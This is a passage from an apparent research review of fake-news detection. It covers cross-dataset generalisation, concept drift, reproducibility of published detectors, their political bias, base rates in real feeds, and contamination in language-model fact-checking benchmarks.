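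They conclude that a change of genre is by itself a substantial cause of failure. The figures for DeBERTa don't support this well. Trained on collections of articles, it averaged 0.57 on other articles and 0.53 on posts and short claims. Trained on posts and short claims, it still did better on articles, averaging 0.55 against 0.52. Articles seem to be slightly easier whatever the model trained on, and matching the genre adds perhaps a point. Grouping the datasets by topic gives similar results. With only ten datasets, either grouping could reveal only a large effect.

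Differences in labelling are easier to see. FakeVsSatire and Horne count satire as real, because their makers wanted to separate it from deception. DeBERTa gave an article headlined "BREAKING: Bridge Collapse Claims Hillary Clinton, 14 Others" a 98% probability of being fake. Most readers would agree, since the story is invented, but it is labelled real, so the prediction counts as an error. LIAR-PLUS, an extension of LIAR, has six ratings, and the researchers had to draw a line between "barely true" (fake) and "half true" (real). A detector could score well under all of these rules only if it could recognise which dataset an item came from.

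Other mistakes suggest that detectors rely on the form of a text. DeBERTa was 99.9% sure that a tweet announcing a World Health Organization Covid-19 project was fake. Dell'Oglio and colleagues attribute this error to hashtags and similar features of social media posts. In the Syria dataset, invented reports of massacres passed as real when they named places and kept a neutral tone.

Detectors lose accuracy on new datasets even when the topic stays the same. In *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection*, Hoy and Koulouri (2025) report that accuracy fell by about 30% between datasets in their earlier study of four political news datasets. They also cite a study in which accuracy fell by 39% from political to celebrity news, so a new topic may add to the loss.

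### From publisher ratings to fact-checked links

Most cross-dataset tests use site-level labels for both training and testing. Hoy and Koulouri trained on site-level labels but tested on articles shared on Facebook that a fact-checking organisation had rated one by one. Their training set combined the 2020 and 2021 editions of NELA-GT, with at most 285 articles per outlet so that no outlet could dominate. It had 10,529 fake and 10,487 true articles. For testing, they drew balanced samples of 1,000 articles.

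They compared models that use an article's words with models that use only measurements of style, such as the share of exclamation marks, average word length and a readability index. They also added four counts from the web page: advertisements, links to other sites, links to Facebook and links to Twitter. They reasoned that people often publish fake news to earn advertising money, so the page should show signs of it. Gradient boosting, which appears in the table, adds up many small decision trees. All figures are accuracies, and guessing would give 0.50.

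| Model | Held-out NELA articles | Facebook links |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Small neural network on discounted word counts | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights) | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Gradient boosting on style | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Gradient boosting on style and page counts | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| The same with only 33 features | 0.91 | 0.76 |

BERT's perfect score comes from random folds, in which the same outlets appear in the training and test data. On Facebook, BERT flagged 82% of the fake articles but also 47% of the true ones, while the fifth model flagged 77% and 28%. If 10% of the articles were fake, about 16% of BERT's flags and 23% of the fifth model's would be right, so neither is close to usable without a person checking every flag.

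To find out which features were useful on both the NELA and Facebook datasets, Hoy and Koulouri shuffled one feature at a time among the articles and measured how much accuracy fell. Thirty-three features helped on both, including all four page counts. Exclamation marks ranked first in each dataset. The number of advertisements, words in capital letters and links to Facebook also ranked high, as did numbers and single quotation marks.

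The last row of the table slightly overstates performance because the researchers chose the 33 features partly by their importance on a sample of the Facebook links, then tested the smaller model on links from the same collection. That choice could easily account for a gain of one point. The gain from the page counts is more credible because it appears with most of the style measures they tried, although the test data had only 798 true articles and the repeated samples of 500 overlapped heavily.

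These features describe how a site earns money and addresses its readers, so the model still classifies the kind of publisher, not the claim. They seem to be more general signs of publisher type than vocabulary is. A site could remove them, but fewer adverts would reduce its income and duller headlines would attract fewer readers.

### Does a detector wear out?

News changes even if the publishers don't. Horne, Nørregaard and Adali (2019), in *Robust Fake News Detection Over Time and Attack*, describe this with the standard idea of concept drift. If x is an article's features and y its label, the data at time t follow a joint distribution

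pₜ(x, y) = pₜ(y | x) pₜ(x).

Either pₜ(x) or pₜ(y | x) can change. If only pₜ(x) changes, new topics and phrases appear, but the same features still go with the same labels. Horne and colleagues call this virtual drift and expect it to be the common case in news. Real drift is a change in pₜ(y | x), for example when an outlet that used to invent stories starts to report accurately.

One study followed 48 outlets that cover American politics through 40 weeks of 2018, collecting about 158,500 articles labeled by site rather than individually. Its classifiers used hand-made measures of content and style. Their performance declined over the ten months, but more slowly than the researchers had expected. Individual groups of features performed erratically, but all of them together were fairly stable. Continually updating the model with new articles (online learning) reduced the decline further.

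The classifiers also lost only a little performance on outlets absent from training, whereas Zhou and colleagues' RoBERTa lost far more. A few dozen measures of style give a model much less chance to memorise an outlet than the full text. Horne and colleagues also chose their outlets from the extremes of the ratings, which makes the groups easier to separate.

People's names are the part of the vocabulary most likely to go out of date. Suppose a hoax campaign targets a senator, so that 90% of the training articles that mention her are fake, and a year later the share is 30%. A model that has learned to predict a 0.9 probability of fake whenever her name appears would then have an average cross-entropy loss of 1.64 on articles that mention her, compared with 0.69 for predicting 0.5 every time. This is drift for a model that relies on the name, even though no individual article has become more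 or less true.

Models learn cues that can go out of date, such as the celebrity names in FakeNewsNet. Replacing names with a neutral marker before training removes that cue but leaves the others. Verma's linear model still did well on ISOT without its 100 strongest words, so masking names would probably not stop a model from learning a publisher's house style.

Performance seems to fall much more over time in Kishi and colleagues' results. Their BERT had an F1 of 0.787 on held-out articles from NELA-GT-2019 and 0.613 on the 2020 edition, although the labelling rules were the same. But the 2020 edition also covers twice as many outlets and has a much larger share of fake articles. A model trained when fakes were scarce will tend to label doubtful articles as real, so it will miss many fakes when half the articles are fake. The 17-point drop therefore reflects changes in the outlets and the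 share of fake articles as well as a year of news.

On ISOT, by contrast, Verma's models lost almost no performance when trained on older articles and tested on newer ones, presumably because Reuters' house style hardly changed. A chronological split is a hard test only if the cues a model uses stop working during the period. Cues tied to a hoax about one senator may stop working within a few weeks, but house style lasts for years. A paper that reports a small loss over time should therefore also report how many publishers appear on both sides of the split.

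### When the training data include the future

Time is an additional problem for models that use readers' behaviour, because the record of who shared what keeps growing. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Fake News Detection*, point out two ways later information gets into training. A random split lets a model learn from articles published after the ones it is tested on. Even if the articles are split by date, researchers usually build the graph of users and articles once, from all the engagements in the dataset, including those after the training period.

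In their own experiments, Kim and colleagues linked two articles if the same users reposted both. If E is a table with a row for each user and a column for each article, the link weights are the entries of EᵀE. CSI links users by multiplying nearly the same table in the opposite order. Kim and colleagues put the oldest 70% of the articles in the training set and the newest 20% in the test set. They built one graph from the engagements up to the end of the training period, a second for validation and a third for testing.

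Under these conditions, the F1 of four existing graph detectors on FakeNewsNet fell by up to 8.6 points. The experiment did not include CSI, but CSI's user features apparently also came from all the articles, so its published accuracy may be similarly inflated.

To reduce the loss, Kim and colleagues looked for a sharing pattern that doesn't depend on the date. They found that users with at least three reposts tend to share either only fake or only real news, and that the tendency is stronger among those who repost quickly (within 30 minutes for PolitiFact stories and within 5 minutes for GossipCop). A link made by fast reposts is thus more likely to join two articles with the same label.

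Their detector, DAWN, counts four kinds of repost behind each link: early and late reposts by habitually early users, and early and late reposts by everyone else. A small network turns the four counts into a new weight between 0 and 1. Training compares clean links, which join two articles with the same label, with noisy ones, which join a fake and a real article, and adds the penalty

max(0, m − (w_clean − w_noisy))

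for each pair, where m is a chosen margin. With m = 0.5, a clean link at 0.7 and a noisy one at 0.6 cost 0.4, and the cost disappears once the weights are 0.5 apart. A graph network then classifies the articles, using BERT vectors of their text and the new weights. The figures are F1 scores with the chronological split.

| Model | Evidence | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | text | 0.817 | 0.691 |
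| GCNFN | text and spread | 0.823 | 0.829 |
| DECOR | text and shared users | 0.847 | 0.857 |
| DAWN | text, shared users and speed | 0.898 | 0.930 |

GCNFN is Monti and colleagues' graph network. DECOR, the best of the older models here, also adjusts the link weights, but it uses the number of links each article has, which changes as people keep sharing.

DAWN's lead on PolitiFact is 4.5 points of accuracy, or about five of some 120 test articles. Its lead on GossipCop is larger, but the dataset may explain part of it. Kim and colleagues attribute the fast reposts to confirmation bias and the appeal of celebrity gossip. However, nearly all the real GossipCop articles come from E! Online, and automated accounts that repost everything the site publishes would also act within five minutes and share only real news. In that case DAWN would be detecting the accounts that promote E! Online most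 regularly. Repeating the experiment without accounts that post mechanically would help decide between the two explanations.

DAWN does not train on future data, but its test graph contains every repost up to the end of the test period. Its score therefore doesn't measure how well it would judge a story in the first hour.

### What do methods for transfer gain?

To help a detector transfer to new domains, some designers train a second network to predict which domain an article came from, and train the main network to produce vectors that make this prediction fail. They hope that only general signs of falsehood remain in the vectors. This can work if every domain contains comparable true and false items. If one publisher supplies all the real articles and none of the false ones, hiding the publisher also hides the label, so the main network must either lose accuracy or keep information that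 identifies the publisher.

Virtual adversarial training, which Kishi and colleagues used to learn from NELA's text without its ratings, instead makes predictions stable under small changes to the input. The averages below cover the six ways to train on one of their three smaller datasets (Kaggle, FakeNewsNet and ISOT) and test on another.

| Training data for BERT | Average F1 on other datasets |
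|---|---|
| One small dataset | 0.46 |
| The same, plus NELA text with virtual adversarial training | 0.45 |
| The same, plus NELA articles with outlet ratings | 0.73 |
| NELA articles with outlet ratings alone | 0.74 |

The adversarial method helped in four of the six cases, by up to 8 points, but performance fell 20 points when the model trained on Kaggle and classified ISOT. Making a model more consistent doesn't help if it relies on the wrong cue. The ratings helped much more, but the small dataset contributed nothing to the gain, since NELA alone did slightly better in five of the six comparisons in the last row. The gain came from the variety of 261 outlets, though most of the test labels also describe publishers.

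MERMAID's mixture of experts gave a smaller gain. Trained on nine datasets and tested on the tenth, it averaged 0.63 against 0.60 for DeBERTa, whose vectors it uses, and it was the best trained model or tied for best on six of the ten. MERMAID no longer led on average when Dell'Oglio and colleagues removed the two datasets that contain satire, which make up about 1% of all the items. Both models averaged 0.58 over the remaining eight datasets. MERMAID's score fell by 15 points on Celebrity and 14 on the Notre-Dame fire, but rose by 13 on Cidii.

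With only 200 items from each dataset, MERMAID did much worse than DeBERTa, and its F1 on Cidii was 0.25. The gate was no longer spreading articles among the experts as it should. On seven of the ten datasets, the entropy of its weights was below 0.06, roughly the entropy of a 99-to-1 split between two experts. In a separate experiment, doubling the training items raised the score on Cidii from 0.52 to 0.82 but lowered it on ISOT from 0.92 to 0.85.

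None of these designs helped as much as 200 labelled items from the target dataset helped DeBERTa. A platform could label a similar small sample whenever a new subject appears, but fact-checkers need time, so the sample would arrive after the first wave of sharing. Horne and colleagues prefer to keep retraining on new articles with site-level labels, which are available immediately. In their simulations, models retrained this way recovered when unreliable outlets changed their writing to evade detection, but fixed models did not. The method needs a steady supply of articles from unreliable outlets, and performance fell sharply when the researchers cut off that supply.

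## What mistakes do published detectors make when others re-run them?

Bozarth and Budak wanted to compare other researchers' detectors on the same data, and their main difficulty was obtaining them. They reviewed 23 detectors and sought the code for 17. Three of the 17 papers linked to it. They emailed the researchers who wrote the other 14, and five replied. They then dropped two of those models because they didn't know the programming language, and a third because it seemed to overfit.

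The third model uses features of a web page's HTML code, and its paper reported an accuracy of 0.86 on random folds. When Bozarth and Budak trained it on 90% of the sites, it had a ROC-AUC of 0.92 on those sites and 0.69 on the rest. Leaving it out probably makes the published detectors look a little better as a group. The five that remained are:

| Detector | Evidence | Method |
|---|---|---|
| BTC | article text: measures of style and emotion, place names, summed word vectors | many weak classifiers combined |
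| NELA | article text: 122 measures of style, emotion and complexity | many decision trees |
| RDEL | headline and body: frequent words and word pairs, and how similar the two parts are | small neural network |
| HOAX | who shared or liked each article | labels passed between articles through the users they have in common |
| CSI | text and timing of tweets, and who posted them | LSTM and user scores |

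Bozarth and Budak retrained all five detectors from scratch on two datasets, so their study tests the designs rather than the published scores. One of the five, RDEL, was originally built for a different task, judging whether an article's body agrees with its headline.

### Three tests on two collections

The first collection, Election-2016, starts from tweets. For each day between December 2015 and January 2017, it has 5,000 random tweets that mention Trump and 5,000 that mention Clinton, along with the articles they link to. That gives 231,600 articles from 1,390 sites. The second consists of 304,100 articles from 130 of the outlets in NELA-GT-2018, and has no tweets. In both, the labels are Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of the sites, and roughly one article in seven or eight is fake. (The paper's own percentages, 16% and 14%, are slightly higher than its counts imply.)

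Each detector went through three tests:

- random folds, with 80% of the articles for training and 20% for testing;
- forecasting, with training on articles from before a randomly chosen date and testing on later ones, for ten dates;
- unseen domains, with training on 90% of the sites and testing on the other 10%, repeated ten times.

On NELA-GT, RDEL's ROC-AUC was 0.97 with random folds but 0.72 on unseen domains, even though Bozarth and Budak had deleted 4,100 site names and related phrases from the articles. This drop is consistent with what Zhou and colleagues found with RoBERTa on the same collection. Bozarth and Budak suspect that other habits still identify a site, such as The New York Times's custom of calling the president "Mr.". BTC, which also relies on the words themselves, showed a similar pattern. The NELA classifier, which uses only measures of style, was steadier. Its ROC-AUC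 on Election-2016 was 0.80 with random folds, 0.82 when forecasting and 0.73 on unseen domains.

The choice of collection mattered about as much as the choice of test. With random folds, BTC reached 0.96 on NELA-GT but only 0.78 on Election-2016. Bozarth and Budak point out that almost every Election-2016 article is about one of two people, so the topic gives a model little help. The number of articles per site may matter too. The median site has 13 articles in Election-2016 and about 1,120 in NELA-GT, so a model has far more chances to learn each site's style in NELA-GT.

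CSI and HOAX, the two detectors that use readers' behaviour, lost less performance on unseen domains than the others. This may be because people who share articles from known fake sites probably share from unknown ones too, and that pattern doesn't depend on a new site's wording. But NELA-GT has no tweets, so this finding comes from only one collection, which covers one election.

Election-2016 also gives CSI far fewer posts per article than its original data did. It has 1.16 million tweets for 231,600 articles, or about five per article, compared with 597 posts per story in the Twitter data of Ruchansky and colleagues. This leaves the LSTM in CSI's Capture module almost no sequence to process. But the average user appears about five times, twice as often as in the original data, which should help the user scores. The experiment is therefore an independent test of CSI's user information more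 than of its timing component.

### Second by one metric, fourth by another

On unseen domains in Election-2016, CSI ranks second of the five detectors by ROC-AUC and fourth by F1. It has the highest precision and the lowest recall, while the other four generally have higher recall than precision.

The two rankings can differ because the threshold affects F1 but not ROC-AUC. CSI orders the articles fairly well but flags few of them. A lower threshold would raise its recall but lower its precision somewhat, and might well raise its F1. Bozarth and Budak would choose CSI where a false alarm does serious damage, for example when an advertising company bans sites. Where people will review every flag, they would choose a detector with high recall.

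In the comparison of bias, HOAX has the best average F1 on unseen domains, at 0.42. CSI's original F1 on Twitter was 0.894. These two numbers are hardly comparable, even apart from belonging to different detectors, so the gap between them is weak evidence of a collapse in performance.

Half of the stories in CSI's original data were fake, so flagging every story would have given an F1 of 0.67. In Election-2016, where 13.5% are fake, it would give about 0.24. If CSI's original precision and recall were both 0.894, it wrongly flagged 10.6% of true stories. With the same error rates on Election-2016, its precision would be 0.57 and its F1 0.69. The scarcity of fakes alone would therefore lower its F1 by about 0.2. The rest of the gap reflects the other changes, which were new sites, labels that described sites instead of stories, and only a handful of tweets per article.

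### Who is wrongly flagged?

Bozarth and Budak also sorted the errors by kind of site and story. They did this mainly on Election-2016, because 130 outlets were too few to show significant differences. The table lists the credible articles that detectors flagged more often than others.

| Credible articles | Compared with | Detectors that wrongly flagged them more often |
|---|---|---|
| From conservative-leaning sites | liberal-leaning sites | all five |
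| From the third of sites with the least traffic | the third with the most | all except HOAX |
| From sites up to three years old | older sites | BTC and HOAX |
| About scandals | election news and policy | BTC, NELA, RDEL and HOAX |

HOAX had the largest gap. Its false positive rate was 40 percentage points higher for credible conservative-leaning sites than for credible liberal-leaning ones. The share of fake articles it missed was 57 points higher for liberal-leaning sites than for conservative-leaning ones. The likely reason is that HOAX classifies articles only by their audience. If many readers of a conservative newspaper also share articles from fake right-wing sites, HOAX can label the newspaper's articles fake too.

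Bozarth and Budak offer two other explanations. Few liberal-leaning fake sites were available for training, so the detectors may have learned to associate fake news with conservative subjects and readers. Some labels may also be wrong, in which case some of the "false" alarms would be correct. Bozarth and Budak cite a 2018 book which argues that some traditional right-leaning outlets repeated false claims from fake sites.

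Four of the five detectors missed more fake articles about the election itself, such as reports on polls, than fake articles about scandals or policy. Some of these misses may not be errors, because "fake" here means that the article came from a fake news site, and such a site may report poll results accurately. Fact-checkers could settle this question, and the one about flagged articles from credible conservative sites, by rating a sample of each without being told the source.

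HOAX's false positive rate was also 10 points higher in the days after a scandal broke, perhaps because people briefly changed what they shared. The other detectors' error rates hardly changed after scandals, debates or the party conventions.

Giving up a little F1 removes much of the political gap. The NELA classifier has an average F1 of 0.39, against HOAX's 0.42, but its false positive rates for conservative and liberal sites differ by 10 points instead of 40, and it misses fakes at the same rate for both. Scores vary so much with how the sites are divided that the 0.03 difference may not be real. Bozarth and Budak found a similar but more modest tradeoff for site age. For small sites and scandal stories, any reduction in bias came with a much lower F1.

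Bozarth and Budak used t-tests for these comparisons and corrected for making many at once. After the correction, only the NELA classifier's political bias stopped being significant. But ten random divisions of the same sites share most of their training articles, so a t-test that treats them as independent will tend to find too many differences significant. The large gaps would surely survive a stricter test, though some of the small ones might not.

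### A competition won without recognising a single denial

*Measuring What Counts* (Scarton, Silva and Bontcheva, 2020) gives a clearer example of how a metric can rank the wrong system first. It re-scores the entries to RumourEval, a competition held in 2017 and 2019. In one RumourEval task, systems classify each reply to a rumour as support, denial, question or comment. Denials and expressions of support matter most for exposing a false rumour, but about two-thirds of the replies in the 2017 data are comments.

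| 2017 system | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Geometric mean of recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "comment" | 0.742 | 0.213 | 0 |
| Turing | 0.784 | 0.434 | 0 |
| ECNU | 0.778 | 0.467 | 0.214 |
| NileTMRG | 0.709 | 0.452 | 0.363 |

Turing won in 2017 on accuracy, the official metric, although it misclassified every denial. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four classes, is usually used for unbalanced data and became the official metric in 2019. ECNU would have won in 2017 on macro-F1, although it recognised only 1% of denials.

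Scarton and colleagues prefer the geometric mean of the recalls, which multiplies the four recalls and takes the fourth root. If any recall is zero, the result is zero, so a system that misses every denial can't make up for it by being good at comments. NileTMRG comes first by this measure, although it is less accurate than always answering "comment". In 2019, eventAI likewise came first by the geometric mean, although it was eleventh of thirteen by accuracy and third by macro-F1.

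Their other recommended metric uses hand-chosen class weights of 0.40 each for support and denial, 0.15 for questions and 0.05 for comments. When they substituted weights that one of the teams had used in training, the fifth-placed system moved to first, although it recognised only 6% of the supporting replies. A weighted metric is therefore only useful if its weights are well chosen. Stating the weights at least lets readers disagree with them, whereas accuracy implicitly weights each class by its size.

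*A Systematic Review of Machine Learning Approaches for Detecting Deceptive Activities* (2024) found that 86.1% of the studies it covered did not deal adequately with unbalanced classes. In 63.9%, the tuning of model settings was inconsistent or undocumented. In some of these, the researchers had tuned one model but not its competitors, which by itself can make the tuned model score highest.

### Would the gain survive another run?

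Adding information about users raised CSI's accuracy on Twitter by 3.8 points, or about six stories per test set, and Ruchansky and colleagues give no measure of spread. A simple test of such a gain counts only the stories on which the versions with and without user information disagree. Suppose the full model was right on ten stories that the smaller one got wrong, and wrong on four that the smaller one got right. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time, so the gain could easily be luck.

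If the same ratio held over all five folds, the split would be 50 to 20, which chance would produce less than once in a thousand times. Checking whether CSI's main result is significant therefore requires its prediction for each story, which a paper can publish as a small file. Even a significant result would apply only to stories from the same pool, because a significance test accounts for chance in which stories were sampled and can't detect whether the model relies on a shortcut.

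Random initialisation also changes results by chance. Verma fixed one random seed for the whole audit, and two runs of the linear models then produced bit-for-bit identical metrics. That makes the work repeatable, but it doesn't show how much the results would vary with other seeds. The five-seed run of DistilBERT described earlier does show this, and it took only about an hour on one consumer graphics card, so computing time doesn't justify reporting a single run for models of this size.

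### Running the same code again

Researchers who obtain the original code and data can usually reproduce the published scores. *FaKnow* (2024) describes a library of many detectors and compares each one's re-run results with those in its paper. Most came close, but one scored several points lower on a 2015 Twitter collection, and three others scored about 3 points higher.

Published detectors are difficult to re-run because their code and data are often hard to get. Madelyne Xiao and Jonathan Mayer's review, *SoK*, surveyed 248 papers on detecting misinformation, and fewer than 30% of their attempts to obtain both code and data succeeded. Of 50 papers that use social networks, they found complete code or data for 14 on their own and contacted the researchers behind 27 others. Nine replied, and six of those could supply code or part of the data. Twitter had also closed the interface researchers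 used to download tweets, which made data harder to obtain.

Xiao and Mayer then re-ran three detectors, one each for articles, accounts and websites, and reproduced the published results. Their closer analysis of two of them shows that a reproducible result can still be misinterpreted. The account detector, TrollMagnifier, looks for Reddit accounts that behave like known Russian trolls. Its paper suggested that it relies on coordinated behaviour, but none of its six features involves time. Only one feature, based on comments on posts that known trolls also commented on, consistently gave an accuracy above 0.6.

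The website detector combines articles, Wikipedia pages, social media accounts, web addresses and traffic figures to rate a site's factual accuracy and political bias. On 11 of 12 test sets, its text features alone did about as well as all its features together, so it is in effect a text classifier. The same comparison would be worth running on every hybrid model.

Only the article detector could be run on new material. This is typical of the field, since fewer than 10% of the papers tested on data from the time of the study and fewer than 5% tested in real time. Those that tested in real time reported steep drops in performance.

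### How rare is fake news in a real feed?

Published estimates of the base rate in real feeds vary enormously, mainly because they count different things.

Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake News on Twitter During the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, matched Twitter accounts to voter records and found that fake news sources supplied nearly 6% of the news people saw. *Citizens Versus the Internet*, a review, also reports from this work that fake news made up 5% of exposures to political content and 1.18% of the average person's feed. It lists another study, of American television and internet use from 2016 to 2018, in which fake news made up 0.15% of the daily media diet.

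*Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* reports that 25% of tweets linking to news outlets pointed to fake or extremely biased sites. Only 12% of the users posted these links, but they tweeted more than the others. A stricter definition that left out extremely biased sites would give a lower percentage of tweets.

More recent estimates differ just as much. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) estimates that 0.08% of all posts on that network link to low-credibility sites. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) analyses the spring 2025 round of the European fact-checkers' survey described earlier. The share of false or misleading posts was 20.1% on TikTok, 8.7% on X and 1.3% on LinkedIn.

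The last column applies the base-rate formula to the earlier example detector, which catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of true items.

| Items counted | Share that is fake | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| All Bluesky posts | 0.08% | 1.5% |
| Average American voter's Twitter feed, 2016 | 1.18% | 18% |
| News seen on Twitter, 2016 | 6% | 55% |
| X posts on selected public topics, 2025 | 8.7% | 64% |
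| TikTok posts on selected public topics, 2025 | 20.1% | 83% |
| Tweets linking to news outlets, 2016 | 25% | 86% |

A platform can raise the rate by running the detector only on certain posts, such as those that link to news or those about health. The rates for 2025 are high partly because the researchers left irrelevant posts out of the total.

These rates are also uncertain. When Amarasinghe and colleagues accounted for how a different choice of search terms would change them, the 95% interval for X widened from 7.3–10.4% to 5.9–14.0%. Over that wider range, between 54% and 76% of the example detector's flags would be correct. The rate also varies by language, and was 17.5% for French posts and 5.0% for Spanish ones. A platform that measured precision in one country could be badly wrong to assume that the same detector would be as precise in another.

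### Deleting a story or sending it to a checker

Suppose a platform considers removing a true story nine times as bad as leaving a false one up. If p is the probability that a story is false, removing it has an expected harm of 9(1 − p) and leaving it up has an expected harm of p. Removal is better only if p is above 0.9.

A detector trained on equal numbers of real and fake stories overstates the probability that a story is fake when fake stories are rarer in use. An output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 when half the stories are fake. In a feed where 1% are fake, those odds must be multiplied by 1/99, which gives a probability of about 8%. The output would have to be about 0.999 for the real probability to reach 0.9. Few detectors have been tested on enough articles to show whether their scores are reliable that close to 1, and evidence from new sites and topics suggests that many are not.

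A detector doesn't need to be nearly as accurate to send stories to fact-checkers as it does to delete them automatically. Suppose 100,000 links arrive in a day, 1,000 of them are fake, and the checkers can review 200. The example detector flags 5,900 links, of which 950 are fake. Deleting them all would remove 4,950 true stories. If the checkers instead review 200 of the flagged links at random, they will find about 32 fakes, compared with about two if they picked from all 100,000 links.

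That is a sixteenfold gain from a detector with a precision of only 16%, but it is still just 32 of the day's 1,000 fakes. When checkers can't review every flagged link, a recall of 95% is of little use, and the useful measure is the number of fakes among the 200 highest-ranked links. Papers could easily report this number but seldom do.

The checkers could do better still by concentrating on the heaviest sharers. In Grinberg and colleagues' data, 0.1% of users shared 80% of the fake news, and in the Bluesky study, ten accounts posted 62% of the links to low-credibility sites. Fake news makes up a far larger share of what such accounts post than of the stream as a whole. CSI's user scores are based on this idea, which carries the risk that HOAX illustrates. Choosing stories by who shares them will send a disproportionate number of credible conservative articles to the checkers. Reviewing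 those articles would take up the checkers' time and delay some posts, but removing them automatically would suppress legitimate conservative news.

According to Xiao and Mayer, moderation on large platforms still depends heavily on user reports and human moderators, while software helps by finding posts similar to ones already flagged. They quote a former head of trust and safety at Twitter, who said in 2023 that nobody had a general automated solution. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace its third-party fact-checking programme with notes written by users, starting in the United States. This removes some of the professional fact-checkers who could have reviewed a detector's flags.

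Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) describes the move as part of a wider retreat in early 2025, when several large platforms cut fact-checking and related staff. The European Union has instead pressed platforms to act against disinformation. Since July 2025, a code of conduct has counted as a benchmark for compliance with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The code's signatories promise to work with fact-checkers and cut off advertising income from disinformation.

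The results so far are modest. Science Feedback estimates that 81% of eligible low-credibility YouTube channels earn money from the platform, compared with 90% of high-credibility ones. Outsiders can't tell how often the platforms' own systems flag true stories. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an analysis of the transparency reports required by EU law, which found that platforms gave no measure of the outcome for 68% of the actions they reported against disinformation.

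## Do large language models solve the problem, and how can they be tested fairly?

The detectors described so far learned from labelled news, and most did much worse on news from other publishers or datasets. A large language model doesn't need this training because its developers have pretrained it on a huge body of text. A user can paste in an article and ask whether it is true.

### Asking instead of training

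In zero-shot prompting, the model gets only instructions, while few-shot prompting adds a handful of labelled examples. Neither changes the model's weights, so the verdict depends on what it learned in pretraining, including facts about people and events and the writing styles of different kinds of website. Researchers can also fine-tune a language model on labelled news, but Dell'Oglio and colleagues point out that this brings back the dependence on a particular dataset.

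Another option is retrieval, in which a program searches the web or a reference work and gives the model the results along with the article. Dell'Oglio and colleagues left retrieval out of their comparison because they couldn't have told whether a wrong verdict came from a bad search or from the model.

On the ten datasets, the prompted models scored below the best fine-tuned detectors on familiar data, but their performance held steady on unfamiliar data, where the fine-tuned detectors failed. This may be a sign of general ability, but the datasets are old enough that the prompted models may have seen them in training.

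### Remembered verdicts

A language model's training data may include the test items or reports about them, a problem called contamination. For example, a false story from the 2016 campaign and the fact-check that debunked it had both been online for years when developers collected the text for current models. Any dataset a classifier wasn't trained on is new to it, but a language model's training data may include material from all ten datasets, so its steady scores across them could reflect contamination instead of general ability. Dell'Oglio and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for this.

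Suppose a model remembers the verdicts on a share m of the test items and gets a share a of the others right. Its accuracy is then

m + (1 − m)a.

With m = 0.4 and a = 0.6, the measured accuracy is 0.76, but the model would classify only 60% of new stories correctly.

Xu and Yan (2025), in *TripleFact*, estimated that contamination inflates scores on conventional fake news tests by up to 23%. The size of the effect depends on the dataset. In *DCR*'s (2025) experiments on LIAR2, a 2024 successor to LIAR that also has six ratings, even the best models that had seen the test data reached only about 45–50% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing.

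One apparent remedy is to test only on claims that appeared after the model's training data ended. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how well this works, using 901 claims on which fact-checkers had published verdicts between October and December 2025. The study asked six language models to write a fact-check of each claim from memory, and compared the evidence in each model's article with that in the professional one.

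The comparison pairs each piece of professional evidence with at most one piece from the model, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and divides this total by the number of professional pieces. If an article has three pieces of professional evidence and their matches score 0.9, 0.7 and 0, the result is 0.53. He et al. flagged a claim as potentially contaminated if it passed a threshold on three similarity measures. They flagged 17% to 29% of the claims, depending on the model.

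The examples show how a model can know the answer to a new claim. One claim was that Barron Trump had announced a 2028 run for the Senate, but he was born in 2006 and the US Constitution requires senators to be at least 30. Another was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks to protect a walrus, a story the BBC had reported in 2022.

He and colleagues wanted to measure how well systems find evidence about new events, and claims like the one about Barron Trump don't test that. Still, "contaminated" is too strong a word for that claim, since a human fact-checker would use the same two facts. The researchers ran each model with web search and compared its scores on the flagged claims with its scores on the rest. They also tested all six models on the 154 claims that none of the similarity measures had flagged for any model. All figures are percentages, and the last row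 is calculated from the labels.

| Model with web search | Macro-F1, flagged claims | Macro-F1, other claims | Accuracy, 154 clean claims | Macro-F1, 154 clean claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.7 | 52.8 | 52.0 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 56.4 | 46.8 | 49.4 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 61.1 | 52.5 | 59.1 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 61.2 | 49.9 | 63.6 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.8 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 55.9 |
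| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.5 | 47.2 | 62.3 | 47.0 |
| Always "refuted" | – | – | 68.2 | 27.0 |

Every model does better on the flagged claims than on the clean ones, by up to 11 points of macro-F1, and the models rank differently on the two sets. Memory may not explain the whole gap, because old, settled facts are also easier to find online. On the clean claims, every model is less accurate than a program that always answers "refuted", though all have a much higher macro-F1. Only 19 of these 154 claims are true, so the ranking could change if a few verdicts were different.

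For the two measures based on meaning, the flagging agreed with human judges on only 76% and 82% of a sample of claims. The developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5 have not stated when the models' training data end, so some of the late-2025 claims may not be new to these models.

### LiveFact

*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that also addresses how much evidence detectors are given. Most datasets provide either no evidence or all the evidence that eventually came out, whereas a fact-checker working on the day has only some of it.

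The dataset covers 737 trending events, after duplicates were removed, collected daily from the "World" section of Google News in November 2025. For each event, it includes search results with three publication cutoffs: three days before the headline date, the date itself, and three days after it. This came to 25,064 items, or about 34 per event. For copyright reasons, each item consists only of a headline, source and publication time.

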